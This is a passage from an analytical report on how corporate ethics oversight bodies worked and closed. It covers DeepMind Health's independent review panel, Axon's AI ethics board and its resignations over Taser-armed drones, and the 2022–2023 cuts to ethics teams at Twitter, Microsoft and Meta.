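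Accounts differ on why DeepMind wanted a panel. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". But Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* (2017) dates the invitation to June 2016 and calls it a response to criticism, which had begun in April with a New Scientist article about the data. Perhaps DeepMind announced the panel in February and finished recruiting it in June. In any case, the company had good reason to expect trouble, because the NHS had recently abandoned a national scheme called care.data after an outcry, partly over plans to share patients' data with companies.

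Suleyman chose the nine reviewers himself, though he had not known any of them beforehand, and wrote that DeepMind needed people who would "yell at us". They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. None of them signed a confidentiality agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading. They were free to talk to journalists at any time. They ran their own secretariat, set their own agenda and hired outside experts without asking DeepMind for approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

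The panel's reviewers could not stop a project, and DeepMind did not have to follow their advice. DeepMind also supplied all the panel's money. It gave £50,000 for the first year and agreed to increase the sum when the reviewers needed more. They spent £59,315 on the secretariat and on specialists in law, computer security, patient involvement and the design of safe equipment.

The reviewers were unpaid at first to show their independence, but the work took more time than some of them could spare. In its reply to the first report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director. For nine people this came to about £55,000, more than the panel's original budget. The panel did not publish a spending total for its second year.

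### What the reviewers found and changed

For their first report, the reviewers commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, which concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor. In data protection law, this means it handled the records on the hospital's behalf, while the hospital remained responsible for them. The firm found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence or its contracts. First Base Technologies spent two weeks testing the security of DeepMind's systems and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity.

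The reviewers did criticise DeepMind's first data agreement with the Royal Free as unclear, though the company had replaced it by then. They also thought DeepMind had done too little to reassure the public that Google would not get hold of patients' records.

medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, was scathing about the report. medConfidential accused the reviewers of avoiding criticism by "avoid[ing] looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". There is something in this. Having established that the hospital was legally responsible for the records, the panel declined to comment further on data protection, which was the main public complaint. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it supplied the records. DeepMind then admitted that it had underestimated the rules on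 patient data and said, "We got that wrong". The regulator and the press had more to do with that admission than the panel did.

The panel did change the product, however, so it would be unfair to call it ornamental. One of its consultants, Hu-Tech, had examined Streams and recommended reworking the button clinicians used to indicate whether they would see a patient, adding a warning for when the phone lost its signal, and improving the ways to sort lists of patients. According to the second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), DeepMind had developed a signal warning, improved the filters, and replaced the button's yes-or-no answer, which experts thought ambiguous, with three options. The ambiguity could matter a good deal if two doctors each assumed that the other was going to the bedside.

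These decisions are small, but they meet the test of influence fairly well, because a documented change followed a written recommendation. The evidence is weaker for the panel's advice that DeepMind should publish all its public-sector contracts. DeepMind promised to and later published its agreement with Yeovil hospital, but it had already released three contracts and might well have continued without being asked. It rejected some other suggestions, saying for instance that hospitals were responsible for infection risks from phones on the wards.

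It is less certain how much the reviewers knew about DeepMind's plans. Quartz reported some confusion at the press briefing for the first report. One reviewer, the technology investor Eileen Burbidge, spoke about DeepMind's use of AI, and a company representative then contacted the reporter to say that Burbidge might have misspoken and that Streams used no AI. The written report was correct on this point. Huppert could offer only his "interpretation" of what DeepMind had originally intended to do with NHS data.

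The Wall Street Journal later reported, in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* (2019), that there had been persistent arguments about the panel's effectiveness, including some about its freedom to speak. One claim was that DeepMind told the reviewers less because nothing prevented them from repeating it, but at least one member disagreed. The annual reports give that member some support. The reviewers read the unredacted contracts and the company's letters to regulators, and described DeepMind as very open with them. Still, a company could well share old contracts freely but be guarded about future strategy, which the panel turned to in its second year. Confidentiality agreements might have got the reviewers more information, but could also have prevented them from publishing their most important warning.

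### The warning about Alphabet

That warning appeared in June 2018. The reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. They were asking about commitments that went beyond the law, since contracts and regulation would still bind DeepMind whoever was in charge. They recommended that the company entrench its separation from Alphabet and find ways to make its public promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. In an interview for BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), Huppert also raised the possibility of Suleyman leaving.

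DeepMind Health promised on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, but its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. The review panel thought the storage was secure and saw no plan to use the data for advertising. It asked DeepMind to explain exactly what the promise meant before people concluded that the company had broken it.

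The reviewers also asked how the division would make money, since it had done most of its NHS work for free. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King, who led the division's clinical work, replied that the business model was still in development (King, 2018). He promised greater clarity about the "binding legal frameworks" behind the NHS partnerships and pointed out that hospitals controlled their own data. His reply did not address the reviewers' main worry, which was about promises that no law or contract enforced.

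Relations between the company and the panel nevertheless seemed to be settling down. The reviewers had written 12 principles for health technology companies, covering areas such as privacy, fair profit and competition, and DeepMind Health agreed to assess itself against them every year. Three new reviewers were about to replace three of the original ones. The company also gained some control over the panel. The reviewers agreed to give it at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on appointments. Suleyman held that post and had chosen the first members, so the second change mostly formalized a power he already had.

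Five months later, on 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that DeepMind would hand the Streams app and its team to Google, which they said had the scale and experience to offer the app around the world. The team would stay in London under King, current NHS projects would continue, and hospitals would keep control of their data. Google completed the transfer in September 2019.

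The announcement did not mention the panel, but news soon emerged that it would close. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* (2018) carried a statement in which DeepMind described the panel as a structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity". The company told Silicon UK that such a panel was unlikely to suit an international business (*Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, 2018). The panel's 2018 report seems to have been its last, so the reviewers never jointly assessed the change of ownership they had warned about.

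Reorganisation fits best of the five explanations for a closure. The panel reviewed DeepMind Health, and once Google took over Streams there was little of it left to review. DeepMind's objection was also partly fair, since most of the reviewers were experts on British medicine and public life and would have had less to offer on hospitals in other countries. But DeepMind could have recruited more people or set up similar panels abroad. The objection was a poor reason to stop reviewing the British work, which continued in the same city, under the same manager and with the same hospitals.

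Despite the timing, no direct evidence shows that the June report provoked the closure, and DeepMind would hardly have recruited three new reviewers and agreed to a yearly assessment if it was already planning to drop the panel. More likely, people at Google and DeepMind decided to move Streams for commercial reasons, and nobody with enough authority insisted that the panel go with it. The reviewers had identified this weakness themselves. Their access, budget and right to speak all came from a promise by DeepMind Health's management, and Google was free not to renew it.

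Google did not plan to set up a similar panel after the transfer, or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done, according to Medical Device Network. The Information Commissioner's requirements applied regardless of who owned the app, and the regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

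## Axon's AI ethics board and its mass resignation

Axon's AI ethics board ended in 2022 because most of its members resigned, whereas Google let DeepMind's health panel lapse when it took over the hospital app. Axon, an Arizona company, makes Tasers and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. Over four years, the board changed several company decisions, including one on facial recognition that held until 2025. But it could not stop the chief executive, Rick Smith, from announcing an armed drone less than three weeks after most members had voted against testing one.

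### What Axon promised

Axon set up the board in April 2018 to advise it on AI for policing, which governments had barely begun to regulate. That month 42 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the new members. They warned that body cameras, which were supposed to make the police accountable, were becoming surveillance tools in heavily policed communities, and they asked the board to rule out live facial recognition on the cameras. The letter came too late to have prompted the board, but it illustrates the criticism Axon faced. Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community to join, and most had declined. Some disliked the confidentiality agreement that members had to sign.

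At their first meeting, the members agreed on six operating principles, which were promises by Axon. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company would let members discuss any ethically risky technology while still considering it, and would consult them before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. Axon did not promise to follow the board's advice, and the members had no power to approve or block a product. None of the principles prevented Axon from closing the board.

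Board members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, plus travel, though some turned down the meeting fees or gave them to charity. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help pay for running the meetings and drafting the first report. The centre's director, law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Axon had promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. The Policing Project's web page, *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*, lists three reports.

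The confidentiality agreement was a compromise. Members could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public, but not while Axon was developing it or if Axon never released it. This makes the board's influence hard to measure, because an adviser's greatest success may be persuading a company to drop a bad idea early, and members could not describe those cases.

Accounts of the board's size differ mainly because the size changed. The board had eleven members in June 2019. Axon added three in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. Others must have left, because twelve people voted on the drone in 2022. They included computer scientists, lawyers, community advocates and people with experience in law enforcement. One was a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the critical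 letter in 2018.

### What the board changed

The first two meetings went rather badly because Axon was so careful to keep its promises that its presentations took up much of the time, leaving members little time for discussion. If this had continued, it could have become means–ends decoupling, with Axon faithfully briefing its advisers but getting no advice from them. After members complained, Axon began sending short videos in advance and timing meetings to fit its product schedule.

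The board spent more time on facial recognition than on any other product. Members examined three uses that they expected to be among the less controversial, but all three proved harder than they looked: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Nobody knew how often drivers forgot their licences, so the board could not tell how much good identifying them would do. Asking for the driver's consent would not settle the matter, since people often feel unable to refuse a police officer.

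The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. It made more mistakes with women than with men, and with people of colour than with white people. A false match could also lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous. The board asked Axon to publicly commit not to develop products that match faces to a database. Axon agreed to this and to other recommendations, according to the Policing Project's summary, *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

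The decision is documented, but how much the board changed is less clear. It persuaded Axon to publicly give up the option of putting face matching into a product, which the company was watching closely and some of its customers would have liked. Axon had told members that none of its staff were working on such a product, so the board didn't stop anything that was about to go on sale. Wider opposition to the technology probably helped too. Still, Smith later explained the decision by saying that the technology had not been ready for responsible use, which is very close to what the board had found.

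The advice was also conditional. The board wanted facial recognition kept off cameras at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups of people, and it planned to reconsider if that happened. Some of the organizations that wrote in 2018 had wanted a permanent ban.

The members claimed other successes when they resigned. In *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), a letter published by the Policing Project, they wrote that Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting social media data and had promoted legislation to control the use of licence plate readers. They also took credit for the Community Advisory Coalition, a group of local leaders who commented on Axon's products. It grew out of the board's insistence that Axon's real customers were the communities that police forces serve.

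People leaving a board in protest have some reason to exaggerate what it achieved. But the members admit in the same letter that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions, and Axon could easily have contradicted a claim about its own product. The social media tool is the strongest example, since Axon seems to have given up something it had already built. Promoting legislation is weaker evidence, because a company can support a law without changing what it sells.

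Axon's board is a fair example of recoupling. Axon created it with no formal power, but within about a year it was affecting what the company would develop.

### A year on the armed drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. An ordinary Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers often use a gun when a person with a weapon is too dangerous to approach. An armed drone might save that person's life without putting the officer at risk. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. All nine members who resigned signed this account, but it gives the arguments on both sides.

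Members considered only the use of the drone they found most persuasive, which was to replace a gun when getting close would endanger an officer. They then designed a pilot with the protections they thought it needed. A supervisor would have to confirm that the shot was lawful before the drone could fire, and no drone could fire by itself or carry a lethal weapon. Any AI that helped aim would need an independent audit for racial bias. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, police would publish a report on each use, and Axon could disable the equipment of any force that misused it.

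The board also asked whether Tasers reduce violence, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and fired their guns no less often, though use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that force was 23% more frequent on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the Tasers weren't assigned at random, so the officers who carried them may have been more aggressive to begin with. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but they were in no danger.

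In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon adopted all the safeguards. The four dissenters pointed out that American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. They thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk, and for some of them the deciding factor was that elected legislators would have to approve it.

The majority did not trust police forces to keep to the rules. The United States has some 18,000 forces, of very uneven quality, and courts often shield officers from being sued. A study in Florida found that in an average year forces employed almost 1,100 officers whom other forces had fired. A successful pilot in a well-run department would be weak evidence of what would happen once Axon sold the drones widely. Members also worried that rivals would sell cheaper versions without the safeguards.

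These are serious objections, but most concern American policing and would apply to almost any new police weapon. Friedman and colleagues write that deploying the drones would be inappropriate until the country had dealt with some of these problems. Axon could improve the drone's design but could hardly reform 18,000 police forces, so from the company's side, a year of cooperation had ended with a condition it could not meet. This may help explain why Smith was willing to go ahead without the board, though he did not give it as his reason.

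### Four days in June

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Shortly afterwards, Axon told the board that it was about to announce Taser-armed drones as an answer to mass shootings. Members objected strongly. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*). Axon announced the drones anyway on 2 June.

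The plan differed greatly from the one the board had examined. Axon proposed to keep drones in school ceilings. A remote operator could launch them and use the school's cameras to find the attacker. The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never designed safeguards for schools. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the plan depended on. Many members also thought the plan would not work, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

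The board criticised the plan in public, and Smith defended it over the next few days. On Monday 6 June nine members resigned, writing in a letter that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". A 2025 Associated Press article, carried by Sentinel Colorado, gives the number as eight, but the letter has nine names.

Axon paused the project the same day. Friedman and colleagues present the pause as a response to the resignations, as does MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, and Smith's statement mentioned that some members had chosen to withdraw. The members' vote had not stopped the project, but their resignations did, at least for a time. Other public criticism may also have contributed.

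Smith said he had wanted to start a conversation about a possible solution. He denied exploiting the tragedy in Uvalde and said he had been "catastrophically disappointed" by the police there, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He also thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could hear or answer their technical questions.

Announcing a controversial weapon early has some merit, because the public can still object. In this case it did, and Axon stopped. But the board was already starting work on a public report, with Axon's agreement, so there would have been a better-informed public debate without the announcement. Friedman asked what the emergency was, given that Axon could not produce a working system for a couple of years. Smith's complaint about unanswered questions is even weaker, because Axon announced the product before the board could explain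 its vote.

The members also accused Axon of breaking its promise to consult them. The first principle promised a discussion whenever Axon was considering a risky new application. Drones in school ceilings were clearly a new application, and Axon gave the board only a few days' notice, which was not much of a discussion. A narrow reading of the principles might still allow what Axon did, since it had discussed armed drones with the board for a year and had announced a plan to develop the product but not launched it.

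Of the five explanations for a closure, the closest is that the board took its task seriously and became a burden, as there was a documented dispute over a product just before the end. But Axon didn't close the board to remove an obstacle. It bypassed the board, which is ordinary decoupling, and all but three members resigned because they refused to lend their names to it. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

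The confidentiality agreement did not stop the former members from writing about the drone, because Axon had made it public. They published their account in January 2023. If Smith had quietly continued developing the drone after the vote, the members could have resigned but could not have told anyone why.

### The council that replaced it

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice-president leads it, although Axon describes it as independent. The old board had an outside chair, and an outside organisation planned its agenda.

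A year later, The Markup found neither operating principles nor public reports from the council on Axon's website. Axon said the council would advise on "a limited number of products per year" and refused to let reporters interview its members. It did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising on armed drones. The website no longer mentioned the old board or hosted its reports, which remain available on the Policing Project's site.

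The council also replaced the Community Advisory Coalition, according to the Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder that promotes alternatives to violence. The foundation complained, correctly, that Smith had still not committed to heeding anyone's advice, though he had not done so under the old board either. The bigger loss was that outsiders could no longer see the advice. Axon has offered no example of a decision that the council changed, although a private council could have more influence than a public one because executives might speak more openly to it.

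It is unclear whether the council still meets. When Axon returned to facial recognition in December 2025, its own director of responsible AI, Ann-Li Cooke, explained the safeguards to the Associated Press. The article mentions the old board several times but not the new council.

### Armed drones after the pause

The pause did not last long. Friedman and colleagues wrote that by January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win acceptance for armed drones. In April, Axon said on its website that it saw longer-term opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots. In July, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles, some of which could already distract people with a bang as loud as a rifle.

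Axon's shareholders considered a proposal from the Jubitz foundation to end its armed drone project. In reply, the company estimated that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis with The Markup. A spokesperson said in September 2023 that the project was still at an early stage and nothing was for sale. By then, Axon had shifted its focus from schools to situations where officers or the public were in danger, which is closer to the use the board had studied.

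Smith was attached to the idea before the dispute began. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, imagines a drone with a Taser dropping from the ceiling of a daycare centre and stopping a gunman within seconds. The board was therefore trying to talk a founder out of his own published idea, which may help explain why its advice on this product lost influence within a year.

### Facial recognition returns in Edmonton

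Axon kept its promise on facial recognition much longer, for three and a half years after the board had gone, while continuing research in the laboratory. In the first week of December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force to test facial recognition on Axon's body cameras.

About 50 officers wore the cameras, in daylight only. The software compared the recorded faces with two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and the other listed 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol. Trained staff checked the possible matches afterwards.

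Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate, that rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that police still wanted it. The trial's design addresses one of the board's worries, since an officer who never hears of a match cannot treat a stranger as dangerous because of it. A company also has to test a camera outdoors to learn how it performs in poor light and cold weather.

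Axon said less about the condition that the technology should work equally well for everyone. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all such systems and can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. At first it would not name the software's supplier, which Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later identified as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily suspended their use of Corsight's software after a first assessment warned of possible demographic bias, but the British Standards Institution had given the company a mark of trust after an independent assessment.

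Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected to how the trial began. Edmonton police sent her office a privacy assessment on 2 December, the day they announced the trial, and went ahead without waiting for a reply. They argued that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for her response. McLeod answered that the law made no exception for pilot projects, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She also warned that the trial might be over before her office finished its review. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had looked at the plan in September and raised no objection.

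A "critical fault" stopped the trial's matching for a week. Police asked for three more weeks in January, but it is unclear whether they got them. In April 2026 the commission's chair still expected a report from the police before any further step. Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher quoted by Citizen Lab in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. By November 2026 the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* was describing the trial as finished. It covered the trial's design and the controversy around it but gave no accuracy figures.

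Axon followed the board's advice on facial recognition for years after the resignations because it had made a specific public promise and lost little by keeping it. Live face scanning was unpopular with Americans of all political views, several states and dozens of cities had tried to restrict police use of it, and Axon's main competitor, Motorola Solutions, was also keeping it off body cameras. Legislators and public opinion therefore deserve some of the credit for those three and a half years. Axon followed the advice on drones for only months, because it had promised only a pause and its chief executive badly wanted to continue.

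Some of the practical obstacles to facial recognition on body cameras are also shrinking. In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board noted that a body camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning through a whole shift. In October 2026 Axon announced a new camera, the Body 5, with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). That does not mean Axon will use the extra power for facial recognition.

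When the Associated Press asked Friedman about the Edmonton pilot, he wanted local legislators to debate it first and Axon to publish the evaluations showing that the technology had improved. He did not object to a pilot as such. Under the 2019 advice, the board would have reviewed those evaluations before Axon proceeded. By 2025 Axon had no such board, and it decided itself that the technology was ready to test on the public.

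## Twitter, Microsoft and Meta: bodies closed during cost cuts, 2022–2023

Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed their oversight bodies while each was laying off thousands of people, whereas Axon's board ended in a public quarrel over one product. Microsoft and Meta said their product teams would continue the work. The layoffs help explain when these bodies closed, but not why the companies chose to cut them. Some of the bodies lost nearly all their staff, while the companies shrank by half or far less.

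### Twitter's outside council

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to advise it on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and other dangers to its users. About 100 civil rights, human rights and other groups volunteered on it. They had no power to make decisions and did not review individual posts, according to O'Brien and Ortutay's *Musk’s Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (2022). They advised on Twitter's policies and products in general, not only AI.

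Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in late October 2022. In a *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), sixteen former members wrote that the new management never consulted the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. On 8 December three members publicly resigned, saying users' safety was declining. Musk amplified claims that they and Twitter's former leaders had neglected child sexual exploitation, and the three then faced attacks online. One of the council's advisory groups did work on that subject, and members had no say in how Twitter dealt with illegal material.

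The council's remaining members wrote to Twitter on 12 December, demanding that it stop misrepresenting their role. That evening, less than an hour before they were due to meet Twitter staff, the company emailed them to say it was disbanding the council, which it called "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views. It offered "bilateral or small group meetings" and regional contacts instead, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, which had been a member (CPJ, 2022).

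Saving money can't have been much of a reason to close the council, because its members were unpaid. The change of owner and the dispute over the council explain the closure better, though Musk had done much to start that dispute himself. For about six weeks Twitter did what decoupling theory predicts and left the council idle. But idle advisers can still resign in public, and reporters will listen to them because they were the company's own advisers. That may be one reason a company would close a body it already ignores.

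Twitter's council could only advise, so Patricia Cartes, who set it up for the company, claimed too much when she said that its closure "means there's no more checks and balances". Its members may well have improved some policies over six years, but they did not name a particular decision they had changed.

### The team that audited Twitter's algorithms

Twitter's internal machine learning ethics team left better evidence. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had joined when Twitter bought her AI risk company. According to Gizmodo (2022), the team dated from 2021 and its task was to audit Twitter's algorithms for unintended harm and bias. Twitter let the team publish its findings.

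Its best-known project concerned the program Twitter used from 2018 to crop photographs. The program, trained on records of where people's eyes go, scored every part of a picture for how likely people were to look there first, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020 users complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), that its tests had shown no racial or gender bias.

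Two members of the ethics team and a colleague from another group then retested the program and did find bias. When they joined photographs of two people, the program's choices departed from an even split by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). They found no evidence that the program cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces, which had been another complaint.

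Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, traced part of the problem to the rule of picking a single point. A face that scores only slightly higher than another still gets the whole crop, so a small difference in scores can become a large difference in who appears. They recommended removing this kind of cropping, partly because even a perfectly balanced program would leave people no choice about how they were shown.

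By May 2021 Twitter's phone apps were showing standard photographs in full. The users who complained deserve much of the credit for this change, though Gizmodo attributes it to the team. Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, and it began testing full photographs two months before it published the study. But the researchers got the company to acknowledge a bias it had earlier failed to find, and their recommendation matches what Twitter did, so they came reasonably close to influencing the company's decision.

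A second study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), was more politically awkward. It compared the reach of politicians' posts with and without Twitter's ranking algorithm, using a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a feed showing the newest posts first. In six of seven countries, the algorithm gave the mainstream right a larger boost than the mainstream left. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Twitter could only guess at the cause. The ranking system might have been responsible, or right-wing politicians might have written posts that attracted more comments. Without knowing which, the team had no obvious correction to recommend.

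Platformer also warned that teams like this were fragile. Twitter cut this one on 3 November 2022, about a week after Musk took over, and kept only one member. Staff had expected the cut and hurried to publish months of research first, according to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023). Chowdhury thought ideology had endangered the team, and in remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. She was guessing at the motives of people who had just dismissed her, and a simpler explanation is that Musk wanted to save money quickly and saw no use for the team.

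### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

At Microsoft, an Office of Responsible AI wrote principles and rules for AI ethics, and the Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee recalls that people read the office's principles and said they didn't know how the principles applied. The team showed them, and wrote rules where Microsoft had none. It also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to get designers talking about the harm a product might do.

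Microsoft's team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven, moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, explained the change to the team in a recorded meeting. He said the pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined, saying the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

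Microsoft had a lot to gain from moving quickly. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

Accounts differ on how much the team influenced products. The best test is Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the team warned in a memo that a user could type an artist's name and get images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft rejected those two proposals but made some smaller change.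 Microsoft's reply is better evidence than the employees' account that the team had some influence, although the company did not say what it had changed.

The Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, survived. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in the office and across product teams, and in a statement to CNN it put the total at "hundreds" (Duffy, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, 2023). It also said that some of them belonged to new teams created for this work. A few hundred people could do far more than the seven on the team it closed, so this is a serious answer. But the closed team had explained the rules to designers. Unless the new teams took over that work, the result would be policy–practice decoupling, with good rules that few designers know how to use.

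### Meta's two responsibility teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Facebook (now Meta), set up the company's Responsible Innovation team in 2018. About two dozen engineers and ethics specialists worked with users, academics and outside privacy experts to find possible harms in new and updated products. Stewart praised the team's work in a 2021 blog post. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, according to Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022). The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals. It later told Bove that most of the members were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams.

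Meta had had a separate Responsible AI team since 2019. Its job was to look for problems in the company's AI, such as models trained on too narrow a range of information, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Meta began to decentralise the team in 2022 and broke it up in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure, Verdict reported. In a statement carried by International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use".

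Neither team is known to have stopped or changed a particular product. They may have done so often, but most of their work was private, and outsiders see little of the problems that engineers fix before launch. Twitter's team is easier to assess, mainly because it could publish.

### Were the cuts general or selective?

The Financial Times reported that layoffs across the large technology companies affected dozens of responsible AI staff, out of tens of thousands of job losses, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. Because the teams were tiny to begin with, the share of each team that remained matters more than the total.

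Twitter laid off about 3,700 people, roughly half its workforce (Dang, 2022, *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council*), including all but one member of its machine learning ethics team. It also eliminated its human rights team and much of its public relations staff. The layoffs hit oversight harder than the company as a whole, though other teams were cut too. Twitter seems to have cut most deeply where the work brought in no obvious revenue.

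The evidence that ethics staff were cut selectively is strongest at Microsoft. The company laid off 10,000 people, less than 5% of its workforce, whereas the Ethics and Society team lost about three-quarters of its members and then the rest. The larger of the team's two cuts came in October 2022, three months before the company-wide layoffs, and Montgomery attributed it to the need for speed. The team still had work to do, because Microsoft was expanding the AI products it advised on at the time.

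The evidence that cost-cutting explains the closures is more mixed at Meta. It closed the Responsible Innovation team two months before it laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff. VentureBeat reported that those layoffs included an entire 50-person machine learning research team called Probability, so Meta was cutting technical staff too. Closing the Responsible Innovation team cannot have saved much money, since Meta moved most of its members to other jobs. When Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in 2023, it moved people to a growing business, which cost-cutting hardly explains.

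Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told CNN that Twitter had "provided cover" for other companies by cutting first. This is the kind of imitation DiMaggio and Powell described, but Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team, and Microsoft had cut most of Ethics and Society, before Musk dismissed anyone. Twitter's example might still have made it easier for Microsoft to dismiss the team's last seven members.

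Public concern about AI was growing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 technologists were signing an open letter for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Fading outside pressure is therefore not a good explanation either, at least for AI. Katie Harbath, a former policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that companies had built up safety teams for years and "all they keep getting is criticized", so their chief executives may have wondered whether the investment was worthwhile. If Harbath is right, the teams had stopped providing legitimacy even though outsiders still wanted the work done.

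For Microsoft, though, Montgomery's recorded remarks are better evidence than any of this. He was speaking privately to his own staff, and the company did not benefit from the public learning that commercial pressure was behind the change. Executives wanted to ship quickly, and the team had become a burden, or at least something they could do without.

### What the product teams did afterwards

Ethics staff inside product teams would see designs earlier and not have to wait to be consulted. If placing them there helped, at least one later product decision should have been different.

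Microsoft's statements in 2023 did not include an example of a product modified after it closed its ethics and society team. The example it gave, Bing Image Creator, dates from before the closure, and the modification began with a memo from that team.

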